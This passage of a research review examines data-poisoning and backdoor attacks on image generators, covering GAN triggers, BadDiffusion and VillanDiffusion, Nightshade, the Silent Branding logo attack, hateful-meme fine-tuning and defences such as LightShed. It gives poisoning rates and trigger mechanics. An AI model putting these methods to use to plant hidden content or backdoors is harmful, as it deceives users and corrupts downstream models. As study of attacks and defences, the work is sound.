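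Other theoretical work gives some reason for doubt. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) points out that training averages the loss over noise levels, including those at which the modes are still separate, so training may remain partly insensitive to the modes' weights. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves for a simpler statistical model that, at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the components move apart. These models are most likely to learn the wrong weight for a harmful mode that looks nothing like the clean data, and that weight could be too high or too low.

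### Repetition and memorisation

An attacker with 100 poisoned examples can supply 100 different advertisements or 100 copies of the same one. If they are copies, the model may memorise the picture and reproduce it almost exactly. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, focused on duplicated images because earlier work had found them orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) found that removing near-duplicates from the training data cut the number of potentially memorised examples by a factor of five.

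In a more controlled experiment, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026, *From Modes to Memories*) trained a diffusion model on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times each. Of 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 (33%) were copies of the repeated ones. Those 64 images accounted for 12,680 training examples, or about 20% of the data if the researchers added the duplicates to the original set. Their combined mode weight was therefore higher than their share of the training data.

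A second experiment gave the opposite result. López Amado and colleagues took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and added between 1 and 32 copies each of other images. These ranged from similar photographs to coloured handwritten digits. They drew 100,000 samples from each of two models. An added image appeared among the samples only if the training data contained about eight or more copies of it. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would have generated an image with four copies about 35 times, but no such image appeared.

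Some of these images had still left a trace in the model. To look for it, the researchers fixed the noise level, gave the model an image to denoise, fed the result back in, and repeated this many times. An ordinary image drifts away under this treatment, while a memorised one stays put. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which it stays. For an idealised model and an image with a small share θ of the data, at distance d from its only neighbour, the critical scale is roughly

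d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

The critical scale doubles when the distance doubles, but rises by only about 5% when the copies double from 0.1% to 0.2% of the data. An unusual image therefore needs few copies to leave a trace. Coloured digits had unusually high critical scales after a single copy, whereas photographs like those already in the data needed eight copies. The test flagged 88% of the added digits that never appeared in the samples, using a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of images that were not in the training data. A model can therefore store a harmful image that it has almost no probability of producing.

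A model can memorise an image that isn't duplicated in its training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that images memorised this way tended to be visually simple. The amount of training data and the length of training also affected copying, so a developer may have to accept somewhat lower image quality to reduce memorisation.

### How prompts change the arithmetic

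An attacker's share of the training examples for one concept can be far higher than the overall poisoning rate, and the gap is wider in larger collections. Suppose 1,000,000 clean image-caption pairs include 500 about badgers, and the attacker adds 100 advertisements captioned as badgers. The overall poisoning rate is 100/1,000,100, or about 0.01%. But among the pairs captioned as badgers, the rate is 100/600, or about 17%, so an ideal model would answer one badger prompt in six with an advertisement.

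If the model gives the advertisements a tenth of their proper weight within the badger concept (1.7% instead of 17%), the likelihood formula gives an increase in loss of 0.25 nats per badger example, about 175 times the earlier figure of 0.0014. Only 600 examples in a million are about badgers, so the increase averaged over all the data is just 0.00015 nats. It would be 0.00014 nats if the same 100 advertisements had no captions and the model under-learned them by the same factor. Captions therefore hardly change how much learning the advertisements reduces the average loss, but they make the advertisements appear mainly for people who ask for badgers.

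The attacker also benefits because a useful image generator has to learn thousands of concepts that are rare in its data. A generator that can learn to draw badgers from 500 pictures in a million can probably learn something from 100 more. The figure of 17% may still be too high, because the 500 clean pairs are not the model's only source of information about badgers. It may have known about them before this round of training, and it also learns about them from pictures of similar animals.

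### Retraining on output that users choose

A rare mode can also become more common if the developer trains later versions of a model on its own output. Some image services show users several pictures and train the next model on the ones they pick. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) analyses what happens when some of those users are malicious, for instance because a rival company hired them.

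In their model, a user picks each picture x with a probability proportional to its appeal. Let a(x) be its appeal to honest users, b(x) its appeal to malicious ones, and φ the share of malicious users. If users choose from a large number of pictures and the developer trains only on their choices, one round of retraining turns the distribution p into

p_new(x) = p(x) × [(1 − φ) a(x)/E(a) + φ b(x)/E(b)]

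where E(a) and E(b) are the average appeal of the model's current output to each group. Since the update multiplies the old probability, malicious users can't create a mode that has zero probability, but they can enlarge one that exists. Suppose advertisements start with a mode weight of 0.1%, honest users never pick them, and 10% of users are malicious and find an advertisement 100 times as appealing as an animal. After successive rounds the weight is 0.9%, 4.8%, 8.3% and 9.0%, and it levels off at about 9.1%.

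Without malicious users, the output converges to whatever honest users like most. Wei and Zhang show that with malicious users, the outcome depends on the covariance between a(x) and b(x) over the model's output. If it is zero or positive, so that malicious users don't on balance favour what honest users dislike, average appeal to honest users still rises in every round and converges to its maximum. If it is negative, as with the advertisements, average appeal is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fall or oscillate. Such an attack can still fail, because the choices of honest users push in the other direction.

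Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who preferred some image classes to others and liked aeroplanes most. In each round, the diffusion model generated 50,000 images and trained on 25,000 selected from them. With honest selection, it produced more and more aeroplanes. When an attack algorithm chose 20% of the pairwise preferences to reverse, the model moved towards the classes users liked least, including horses and ships, with no significant loss of image quality. Reversing 20% at random had a weaker and more erratic effect. Mixing real photographs back into the training data pulled the output towards the mix of classes in those photographs, but didn't restore the mix users preferred. A real attacker might be less effective than the simulated one, which knew in advance what share of its reversed preferences would reach the training data.

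## Can poisoned data alone plant a mode in an image generator?

Poisoned data alone can make a prompted diffusion model produce unwanted pictures for one prompt while its other output stays normal. The evidence that this works on generators without prompts is much weaker, and two papers on backdoors dismiss plain data poisoning as a way to attack image generators.

### Two reasons for doubt

Rawat and colleagues struggled to plant harmful content in GANs by poisoning the training data alone. Harmful samples had to make up at least 10% of the data before the generator reproduced them reasonably well, and at that rate the attack was no longer stealthy and training became unstable. They report this in only a few lines, so it is unclear how much the 10% figure depends on the model or the harmful images chosen.

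The 10% threshold is the more informative result, because no attack without a trigger can meet their standard of stealth. The threshold suggests that the publisher's generator, with cigarette advertisements in 1% of its data, might never learn to produce one, which is what we would expect from mode dropping.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, go further and say that traditional data poisoning does not work on diffusion models, because these models learn the score of the data distribution rather than the distribution itself. This is a remark in their introduction, not an experimental finding.

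The reason doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Once training has added noise to the images, their density is smooth and positive everywhere, so it can be recovered from its score, which is the gradient of the log-density. Integrating the score gives the density up to a constant factor, and the constant follows because probabilities add up to 1. A diffusion model that learned the scores of a poisoned dataset perfectly would therefore generate the poisoned distribution. Inaccuracies in real models may still give a rare mode the wrong weight.

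The claim is more convincing if it is limited to triggers in the random noise from which generation starts. During training, the victim's software makes noisy images by mixing each training image with fresh noise, and at the heaviest noise levels almost nothing of the image remains. Whatever images the attacker supplies, the model never trains on starting noise that contains the trigger, so it can't learn a special response to it. To plant this kind of trigger, the attacker has to change how the software makes the noisy images.

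### Adding a second objective to a GAN

Instead of relying on poisoned data, Rawat and colleagues changed the loss function. Their attacks minimise

L_stealth + λ L_fidelity

where L_fidelity is the squared distance between the attacker's target image and the image the generator produces from the trigger, and λ sets how much this counts. Values of λ between 1 and 100 all gave effective attacks.

The attacks differ in how they keep ordinary output normal. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch and uses the normal training loss as L_stealth. ReD starts from a trained generator and penalises any difference between its old and new outputs on ordinary random numbers, so the attacker needs neither the original training data nor the training method. ReX uses the same penalty but adds new units to some of the trained generator's layers and trains only those.

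In the main tests, the target was a cartoon devil's face and the trigger was one list of 100 random numbers. The table shows results for a small GAN trained on CIFAR-10. They are averaged over five triggers, except in the last column, which gives the result for the trigger that was hardest to find. The table includes BAAAN, an earlier attack by other researchers that trains the generator against two discriminators, one for clean images and one for harmful ones. Distances are squared, and a small distance means the image is close to the devil.

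| Generator | Distance when triggered | FID of ordinary output | Closest of 1 million ordinary samples | Closest image found by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| BAAAN | 1.02 | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| TrAIL | 2.26 | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

All four attacks reproduced the devil closely and barely changed the FID. The last two columns test defences. A million ordinary samples included none that resembled the devil, even for BAAAN and TrAIL, whose closest samples were nearer to it than the clean generator's. Neural networks are continuous functions, so random numbers very close to the trigger must also give abnormal images, but ordinary sampling almost never draws them.

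Optimisation was more effective. The defender starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step to bring the output closer to a suspected target. This recovered the devil from every attacked generator except the ReX one. However, the search used the devil image itself as the target, and a real defender may not know what to look for.

The researchers could detect ReX in the small models by inspecting the weights, because it leaves large blocks of zeros in the expanded layers. Inspection did not work on StyleGAN, the large face generator, where they planted a picture of a stop sign. That attack took less than a day on one GPU, added about 18% to the number of parameters and left weights that looked normal. Pruning the digit generators by switching off half of the activations in an early layer spoiled the planted devil image for TrAIL, ReD and ReX with little effect on ordinary output,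 but it hardly affected BAAAN. Rawat and colleagues call these pruning tests preliminary.

An attacker who controls training can also use the method to plant a whole category of images, a broader mode than a single image. In one test, a generator of handwritten digits learned to produce many different pictures of clothing when the first 50 of its 100 random input numbers were zero. The FID between these pictures and real clothing images was 0.97 for ReD and 3.67 for ReX, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained only on clothing.

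### Changing the diffusion process

BadDiffusion, an earlier attack by Chou and colleagues, puts the trigger in the starting noise of a diffusion model. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, give its equations. Let s be the fraction of the original image that survives at a given noise level, which falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise is added. A clean training image x turns into random noise centred on sx. For a poisoned example, the attacker centres the noise on

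sy + (1 − s)r

where y is the target image and r is an ordinary image with the trigger stamped on it.

On the clean path, a pixel with brightness 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 has an average that falls to 0.4 at s = 0.5 and then to 0. On the poisoned path, a pixel that is 0.8 in the target and −0.6 in the stamped image has an average that falls to 0.1 at s = 0.5 and then to −0.6. The clean path therefore ends in noise centred on zero, and the poisoned path ends in noise centred on the stamped image. Generation runs the paths backwards, so ordinary noise leads to an ordinary picture and noise containing the trigger leads to the target.

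The attacker also changes what the model is trained to predict. The model still learns to predict the noise on clean examples, but on poisoned examples it learns to predict the noise plus a multiple of r, which steers generation away from the stamped image and towards the target. Changing the pictures or captions in a dataset could not make an unmodified training program do this.

VillanDiffusion extends the method to more types of diffusion model and more samplers, the procedures that turn a model's predictions into an image. Some samplers add fresh randomness at each step, while others are deterministic once the starting noise is chosen. Chou and colleagues show that the multiple of r has to be twice as large for a deterministic sampler as for one that adds randomness. BadDiffusion always uses the smaller value, which explains why it does poorly with deterministic samplers.

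On CIFAR-10, applying the backdoor loss to about 10% of the training examples was enough for a successful attack with all the samplers tested. With a hat as the target, the FID of ordinary output was better than the clean model's at poisoning rates below 70%. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs, a successful attack needed about 20%, and the FID rose by between 25% and 85%. These poisoning rates are not comparable with the 10% that plain poisoning of a GAN required, because here the attacker also alters how the model is trained on each poisoned example. The attacker trains and publishes the model, and the victim downloads it after checking that its image quality is good.

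The same paper has an attack for text-to-image models that comes much closer to plain data poisoning. It adds the ordinary loss for an image with its caption to the ordinary loss for the target image with the same caption plus a trigger word. An attacker could get the same objective without touching the training program by adding a copy of the target image for every caption in the dataset, paired with that caption and the trigger word at its end. Half the data would then be poison, which is a very high rate. But because the attack can be carried out through data alone, it doesn't depend on changing the diffusion process, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in the introduction.

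Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in this way on captioned faces and on 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. The made-up word "mignneko" worked well as a trigger on both. "Anonymous" worked on the faces but badly on the Pokémon, where adding it hardly changed the model's numerical representation of the caption. As a result, the model tended to draw the target whether or not the caption contained the trigger.

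### Changing only the data

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) changed only the training data, not the training procedure or the sampler. Following BadNets, an attack on classifiers, they picked a target class, stamped a mark on a share of the images from the other classes, and gave those images the target class's caption. They did not stamp the target class's own images. For example, if the target class was garbage trucks, a poisoned picture of a church might have a small black-and-white square in it and the caption "A photo of a garbage truck".

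Pan and colleagues call the mark a trigger, as it would be for a classifier. In the generator, the mark is part of the planted output, and an ordinary request for a garbage truck produces it, so the attack is trigger-free poisoning in this report's terms.

They trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10, with deer as the target class. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, which has ten classes of photograph, and on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 images each. The target class was garbage trucks for ImageNette and binoculars for Caltech15. The mark was either the square, which was a tenth of the image's size, or a faint Hello Kitty pattern over the whole picture. Most results are for poisoning rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

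With the square and a rate of 10%, they asked the ImageNette model for 1,000 garbage trucks. The results were:

- 54.0% showed something else and had the mark;
- 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the mark;
- 0.5% showed something else without the mark;
- 26.1% were normal pictures of garbage trucks.

The mark appeared in 73.4% of the pictures, although the poisoning rate was only 10%. This makes the effect look larger than it is, because all the poisoned images carry the same caption. The fair comparison is with the share of marked images among the training images with that caption:

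pN_other / (pN_other + N_target)

Here p is the fraction of other images that the attacker stamps, N_other is the number of those images before poisoning, and N_target is the number of genuine target images. For Caltech15 at 10%, the formula gives 280/(280 + 200), or 58%. For ImageNette, it gives about 47% if the classes are the same size. Marks were still more common in the output than in the matching training data, an effect Pan and colleagues call trigger amplification.

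| Dataset and poisoning rate | Marked training images with the target caption | Generated: wrong subject, marked | Generated: right subject, marked | Generated: all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | about 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | about 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

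Every marked image in the training data showed the wrong subject. A model that copied the data exactly would therefore have matched the first figure in each row for wrong subjects and produced no marked images of right ones. The models drew wrong subjects somewhat more often than this, but most of the extra marks were on pictures of the right subject. The models had learned to draw the mark separately from the pictures that carried it, and they added it to correct pictures of garbage trucks and binoculars. The mixture formula does not account for such pictures, because they belong to neither the clean data nor the poison.

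Pan and colleagues don't fully explain the amplification. It increased with guidance strength, a setting that controls how closely the model follows its prompt, but the poisoning rate had a larger effect.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, most marked images showed the right subject, so the attack mainly added a blemish to otherwise correct pictures. Wrong subjects became more common from about 5% upwards. The researchers call this a phase transition, but the change looks gradual in the table. On ImageNette, for instance, the share of marked images with the right subject fell only from 33% to 26% as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 10%.

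When the researchers changed captions but added no marks, the model still drew wrong subjects. When they used a clean-label attack, in which every caption matched its picture, the model again amplified the mark but drew no wrong subjects. Wrong captions therefore seem necessary for this attack to change a picture's subject. Stamping images that appeared more than once in the training data raised the share of marked pictures with the wrong subject from 33.8% to 37.8% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only from 54.0% to 54.5% at 10%.

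### How far this answers the doubt

These results show that traditional poisoning can change what a diffusion model draws, which contradicts, at least in that sense, the claim that it does not work on these models. They hold for both a model trained from scratch and fine-tuned models. Output for other prompts stayed normal. The FID was 22.9 for both the clean and the poisoned ImageNette models, and it was slightly better after poisoning on Caltech15.

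Pan and colleagues compared their method, which changes only the training data, with BadT2I, which adds a trigger to the caption and also changes the training objective. Both aimed to produce cats with a mark when the prompt asked for dogs. With 10% of 500 image-caption pairs poisoned, their method produced the wrong animal with a mark in 8.4% of pictures, compared with 11.6% for BadT2I. At 50%, the figures were 53.2% and 58.4%. Control over the training objective helped only a little in this small test.

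Pan and colleagues' result doesn't settle the doubt about GANs, because they use a looser definition of success. They count an attack as successful if requests for the target class give the wrong subject or a marked picture, while other requests give normal output. The planted output doesn't have to appear every time or stay hidden from someone who asks for a garbage truck. The attack on ImageNette would fail both the fidelity and stealth requirements set by Rawat and colleagues, since about a quarter of the generated garbage trucks were normal and an ordinary prompt revealed the problem.

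The shared caption also concentrated the poison, which nothing in a GAN without prompts would do. Pan and colleagues therefore don't show that 10% poison, let alone 1%, would be enough to plant a mode in an unprompted generator.

Their models also didn't have to learn much that was new. The wrong subjects were churches, golf balls and other things already in the dataset, and only the mark was new. The children's book publisher would worry less about a badger prompt that yields a marked otter than about one that yields a cigarette advertisement. The experiment is good evidence that data alone can attach unwanted output to a prompt, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model an entirely unfamiliar kind of picture.

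### Poisoning a classifier through a generator

A planted mode can do harm even if no one looks at the generated pictures, because developers use image generators to make training data for other models. Aiken and colleagues designed TEMPO-Diffusion to exploit this by making the generator insert a few bad examples into one class of synthetic data, so that a classifier trained on the data gets a backdoor.

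This is a training-control attack, in which the attacker controls all of the generator's training. The attacker collects a dataset, trains the diffusion model with a modified procedure and uploads the model to a public site. The victim downloads it and uses it to generate the data. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer and doesn't supply any starting noise.

The method builds on BadDiffusion, with two main changes. First, the noise trigger appears only during part of the denoising process, such as the middle half of its 1,000 steps. Second, training teaches the model to turn the trigger into a malicious picture only when it is generating the victim class. For other classes, training includes the trigger but still teaches the model to generate a normal picture.

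The trigger is small enough that ordinary random noise sometimes has the same effect, so the victim activates the backdoor without knowing it. On German traffic signs, a 4 × 4 pixel trigger produced the planted output in about 15% of pictures of the victim class made from ordinary noise. An 8 × 8 trigger did so in about 1%. The attacker can therefore adjust the mode weight by changing the trigger's size. When the trigger appeared only in the last half of the denoising steps, the attack mostly failed.

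Aiken and colleagues tested three versions, all with a magenta square in the planted pictures. In the one-to-one version, a request for the victim class sometimes yields a picture of one other class with the square. In the same-class version, the picture shows the right class with the square, so its label is correct. In the all-to-one version, the picture with the square can show any class. The models filled in a masked area of an existing image instead of drawing a whole one. The researchers then trained classifiers on the synthetic pictures and tested them on images with the square. They used CIFAR-10, the German signs and CALISA, their own collection of Canadian and US signs in 40 classes.

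In each table cell, the first figure is the share of generated victim-class pictures with the planted output. The second is the attack success rate, the share of test images with the square that the classifier mislabeled in the way the attacker intended.

| Dataset | One-to-one | Same-class | All-to-one | Success rate with a clean generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.5%, 90.6% | 8.8%, 96.5% | 15.0%, 95.0% | 11.6% |
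| German signs | 22.3%, 80.3% | 11.5%, 28.4% | 6.2%, 98.5% | 3.9% |
| CALISA | 2.7%, 100% | 11.7%, 64.4% | 18.4%, 86.9% | 2.5% |

These figures are for a slow sampler that adds randomness at every step. With a faster one, the success rates ranged from 18% to 99%. Accuracy on clean test images fell by at most 4.7 percentage points compared with a classifier trained on a clean generator's pictures. The paper's text gives a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, which doesn't match its table.

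A very small number of poisoned pictures can be enough. The synthetic CALISA data contained 1,000 pictures for each of 40 classes. If 2.7% of one class had the square, about 27 of the 40,000 pictures (0.07%) were poisoned, yet the success rate was 100%. However, a solid magenta square is unusually easy to learn, and a person checking the data would probably notice it. Aiken and colleagues chose it so that they could count the planted pictures automatically.

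Despite the high one-to-one figures, the square, which was meant to make the classifier confuse one class with another, also affected its judgements of other classes. The researchers conclude that the method works for all-to-one attacks but is not yet suitable for one-to-one attacks on classifiers.

A generator poisoned only through its data may do much less harm to a classifier trained on its images. Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers on their models' output, and at low poisoning rates this often weakened the backdoor. With the square on 1% of ImageNette images, a classifier trained directly on the poisoned data assigned 87.1% of marked test images to the target class. A classifier trained on the generator's pictures assigned 0.65% of marked test images to that class, because most of the marked pictures in its training data showed what their captions said. Its accuracy on clean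 images was 96.9%, compared with 99.4% for the classifier trained directly on the poisoned data.

The protection was unreliable, though. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the success rate with generated data was 55.6%. On Caltech15, with the faint pattern as the mark, the success rate was 47.7% even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

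## Can the planted output appear in answer to ordinary prompts?

The planted output can appear in answer to ordinary prompts, sometimes after the attacker has supplied only a few dozen pictures. Pan and colleagues' marked pictures show this, as do three attacks on text-to-image models. Nightshade makes a model produce one thing when asked for another, the Silent Branding Attack puts a logo into pictures of anything, and a third attack makes a model produce hateful images in response to a harmless request.

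### Nightshade

To poison one concept in a model trained on billions of pictures, an attacker only has to compete with the training pictures of that concept. *Nightshade*, published by a University of Chicago team in October 2023, points out that these generally number only in the thousands, a property it calls concept sparsity. At the time, data poisoning was thought to need close to 20% of the training set, which would be infeasible for a model trained on that many pictures.

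The rest of the saving comes from the poisoned pictures. They are clean-label, like the photograph of a bird that an image encoder represents much like a chandelier. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attacker who generates a picture of a cat, then alters a real picture of a dog to bring it closer to the generated one, within a limit on how much the pixels can change.

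In the test on SDXL, the researchers updated the existing model with 100,000 clean image-caption pairs and added the poison. They report that about 50 optimised poison samples, or 0.05% of the new data, could make the model generate pictures of the wrong concept, and that fewer than 100 gave complete control over a prompt's output.

The figure of 50 depends on the size of the update. In an update of 100,000 pictures, a concept that appears in one picture in 2,000 has about 50 clean examples, so 50 poisoned samples would make up about half of the new pictures of it. A training set of billions of pictures, used to train a model from scratch, would contain many more clean examples of the concept, so the attacker would probably need many more poisoned ones.

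The planted output may also vary less than the result suggests. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Branding Attack* that Nightshade steers all its poisoned pictures towards one fixed target image, which the model then reproduces whatever else the prompt says. A prompt for a dog playing in a pool, for example, produces that same cat and no pool. When they used many different cats as targets, the clean pictures outweighed the poisoned ones and the effect faded, or image quality fell. They give example pictures but no success rates, and they were looking for reasons to prefer their own method. Still, a fixed target would plausibly explain why so few samples can work, since 50 pictures that all push the model in one direction should influence it more than 50 that push it in different directions.

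The effect also spreads to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" can damage the output for "puppy" and "wolf", because the model represents these words in similar ways. This spread makes the damage more likely to survive a change of wording, but it also makes the attack easier to notice.

The Chicago team proposed Nightshade as a defence for artists and other content owners. Some companies collect pictures from the web even when asked not to. Artists can make this riskier by treating their pictures with Nightshade before posting them. In this case the "attacker" owns the pictures and the "victim" took them without permission. The altered pictures have to look normal, but the damage to the trained model doesn't need to be hidden. A deterrent works better if developers notice the damage, so its spread to other concepts is an advantage.

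### Does Nightshade still work?

Later work suggests that a developer who expects Nightshade can remove most of it. The strongest evidence comes from *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025). Nightshade is freely available, so anyone can run it on their own pictures and study what it adds. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed identifies altered images, learns how they were altered from publicly available examples, and removes the alterations. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and did not flag any clean ones.

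*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple text instruction, strip many kinds of protective alteration from pictures better than purpose-built attacks do, so a developer may not need a special tool. Another approach is to make the generator more resistant to poisoning. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) proposes a more robust image encoder and tests it against Nightshade by fine-tuning a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, varying the share of poisoned pictures and the limit on the alterations.

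*On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, by Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Nightshade, notes that developers now train on detailed captions written by vision-language models, which produce text from pictures. These models would replace a plainly wrong caption, which hurts an attacker who relies on one. The change should matter less to Nightshade, whose pictures of dogs still look like dogs and would probably get captions about dogs.

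Nightshade may still work against a developer who takes no precautions, but the 2023 result is a poor guide to how 50 pictures would affect a carefully prepared dataset in 2026. The Cambridge researchers wanted artists to know that their work is still at risk even when they use such tools.

### The Silent Branding Attack

In the attack of Jang and colleagues, the planted content is a visible part of the picture, so there is no hidden alteration to remove. In their scenario, a company wants people to see its new logo. Someone working for the company blends the logo into objects in a collection of high-quality images, leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the collection to a site where people share training data. A user downloads it, fine-tunes a model on it and asks for a backpack on a sunny hill. The model draws the backpack with the logo on it.

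This attack works only through training data, but the attacker may supply the user's entire fine-tuning set. It relies on the tendency of text-to-image models to reproduce an object that recurs in their training images, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. To demonstrate this, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures in which a toy appeared in many places and styles but was never mentioned in the captions. When they then prompted the model for scenes such as a cosy campfire, the toy appeared in every picture. Since no word in the captions accounted for the toy, the model did not learn to limit it to particular prompts.

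The main tests used two datasets: 3,000 images from a collection generated with Midjourney, and 78 tarot cards in a single artistic style. The researchers inserted eight invented logos and, in some tests, six real ones that SDXL could not already draw. Their main measure, the logo inclusion rate, is the share of 100 generated pictures in which an automatic detector found the logo. The prompts for these pictures were not in the training data and did not mention a logo. People and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures, each agreed with 85% of the detector's positive findings, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

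With the logo in every training image, the average rates were:

| Model | Midjourney images | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| SDXL | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| FLUX | 23.9% | 33.9% |

FLUX was the newest of the three models and has a different architecture. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly because they also differ in resolution. The attack worked on all three without model-specific changes, which is consistent with the logo actually being in the pictures. Nightshade's alterations, by contrast, have to fool an image encoder.

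The attacker has to poison many of the images. The next table gives the inclusion rates for SDXL when only some of the images contained the logo. The last two columns show the rates on the Midjourney images when the attacker tied the logo to common words, either by adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of poisoned images or by putting the logo only in pictures of backpacks.

| Images with the logo | Any prompt, Midjourney | Any prompt, tarot | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
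|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

A model that had learned its fine-tuning data exactly would match the first column on any prompt. SDXL produced the logo roughly half as often, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found with their marks. Training time may be part of the reason. The researchers measured the rates after 20 passes over the Midjourney images and 50 over the tarot cards. In a separate check, they generated four pictures after each pass. With 25% poison, the first logo appeared after an average of 28 passes for the Midjourney images and 82 for the tarot cards, so longer training would probably have raised the lowest rates. Logos are also detailed and easy to get wrong, and a detector may miss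 a distorted one.

The last two columns show the effect of concept sparsity. With logos in 5% of the images, the rate was nearly 50% for prompts containing the chosen words, more than four times the rate for any prompt with 25% poison. Jang and colleagues call these words triggers, but, like "burger", they are words that people already type. If someone did this to the children's publisher with a cigarette brand's logo, its badgers might carry satchels with that logo whenever an illustrator asked for high quality.

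The attack barely affected the model's other performance. A score for how well images match their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313 on the Midjourney data, and similarity to the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. The poisoned training images were also hard to spot. People viewed 25 poisoned and 25 original images one at a time, knowing that some might have been manipulated, and rejected few of the poisoned ones. GPT-4o rejected slightly more of them, but it wrongly rejected nearly as many originals. When the researchers pasted logos onto images at random, both people and GPT-4o noticed easily.

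The pictures used for this evidence favoured the attack. The researchers preferred complicated pictures, in which a logo is easier to hide, and left out those where it repeatedly looked wrong, such as snowfields. A person who judges pictures one at a time also cannot notice that the same small symbol keeps appearing.

Jang and colleagues suggest a defence based on that repetition, which they call set-based filtering. They gave GPT-4o several training images together and asked about the whole set. Once it had detected the logo in one picture, it kept detecting the logo in later ones. Joining four pictures into a single image also helped, though GPT-4o still missed some poisoned pictures. Filters that check each image against its caption are little use, because adding a logo hardly changes how well the two match. Set-based filtering takes a lot of computation, and the evidence for it so far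 is a handful of examples.

The logo can pass from one model to another if nobody removes it. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered pictures from a poisoned one, and the second model also produced the logo. When about half of the first model's pictures contained the logo, the effect was comparable to training on a dataset in which half the pictures were poisoned. They say the same method could insert hate symbols, though they tested only logos.

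### Harmless prompts and hateful images

Yixin Wu and four colleagues examined hateful output directly in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They chose four hateful memes, images that some online groups use against particular communities. Safety filters often miss such images. One classifier was over 90% accurate at recognising unsafe images but only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

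This is a training-control attack, which a dishonest contractor could carry out. The attacker gives between 5 and 50 variants of one meme an innocent caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on them in the ordinary way. The counts are similar to Nightshade's, but here the planted pictures are the whole fine-tuning set, while the 50 in the Nightshade test were one in 2,000 of the training images.

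To measure success, the researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and used an image encoder to compare them with the original meme. A score of 100% means an exact match, but pictures with no visible connection to the meme still score well above zero. The lowest score for any prompt in the main comparison was 39%. With five poisoned samples, the cat prompt scored 77% for the meme the model learned most easily, but only 53% for another. With 20 samples, the generated pictures closely resembled the meme in all four cases, and with 50, almost nothing of the cat remained.

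The poison also affected prompts the attacker had not chosen. The table gives the scores after fine-tuning on 20 samples with the cat caption.

| Prompt | Average for the four memes | Most easily learned meme |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cat (targeted) | 73.8% | 82.0% |
| A photo of a dog | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| A photo of an airplane | 53.1% | 71.6% |
| A photo of a truck | 45.3% | 55.0% |

Prompts for a dog were about as likely as prompts for a cat to produce something resembling the most easily learned meme. Poisoning with this meme raised the FID on 2,000 ordinary captions from the clean model's 40.4 to 91.9, while the other three memes raised it to between 44 and 47.

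### Why the effect spreads

The researchers attribute the spread to conceptual similarity, which they measure with the clean model's own pictures. For two prompts p and q, they generate n pictures each and compute

S(p, q) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where xᵢ is a picture for p, yⱼ is a picture for q, and sim is the similarity of the two pictures according to the image encoder. If the model draws dogs much as it draws cats, S is high. Even cats and trucks, the least similar pair, scored 60%. For all four memes, the more similar a prompt was to the targeted one, the more its pictures resembled the meme. The pattern was the same when the researchers made dogs the target.

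Similarity plausibly has this effect because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. When training changes those weights so that "cat" leads to the meme, it also changes the output for any prompt the model represents similarly, unless other training examples counteract the change.

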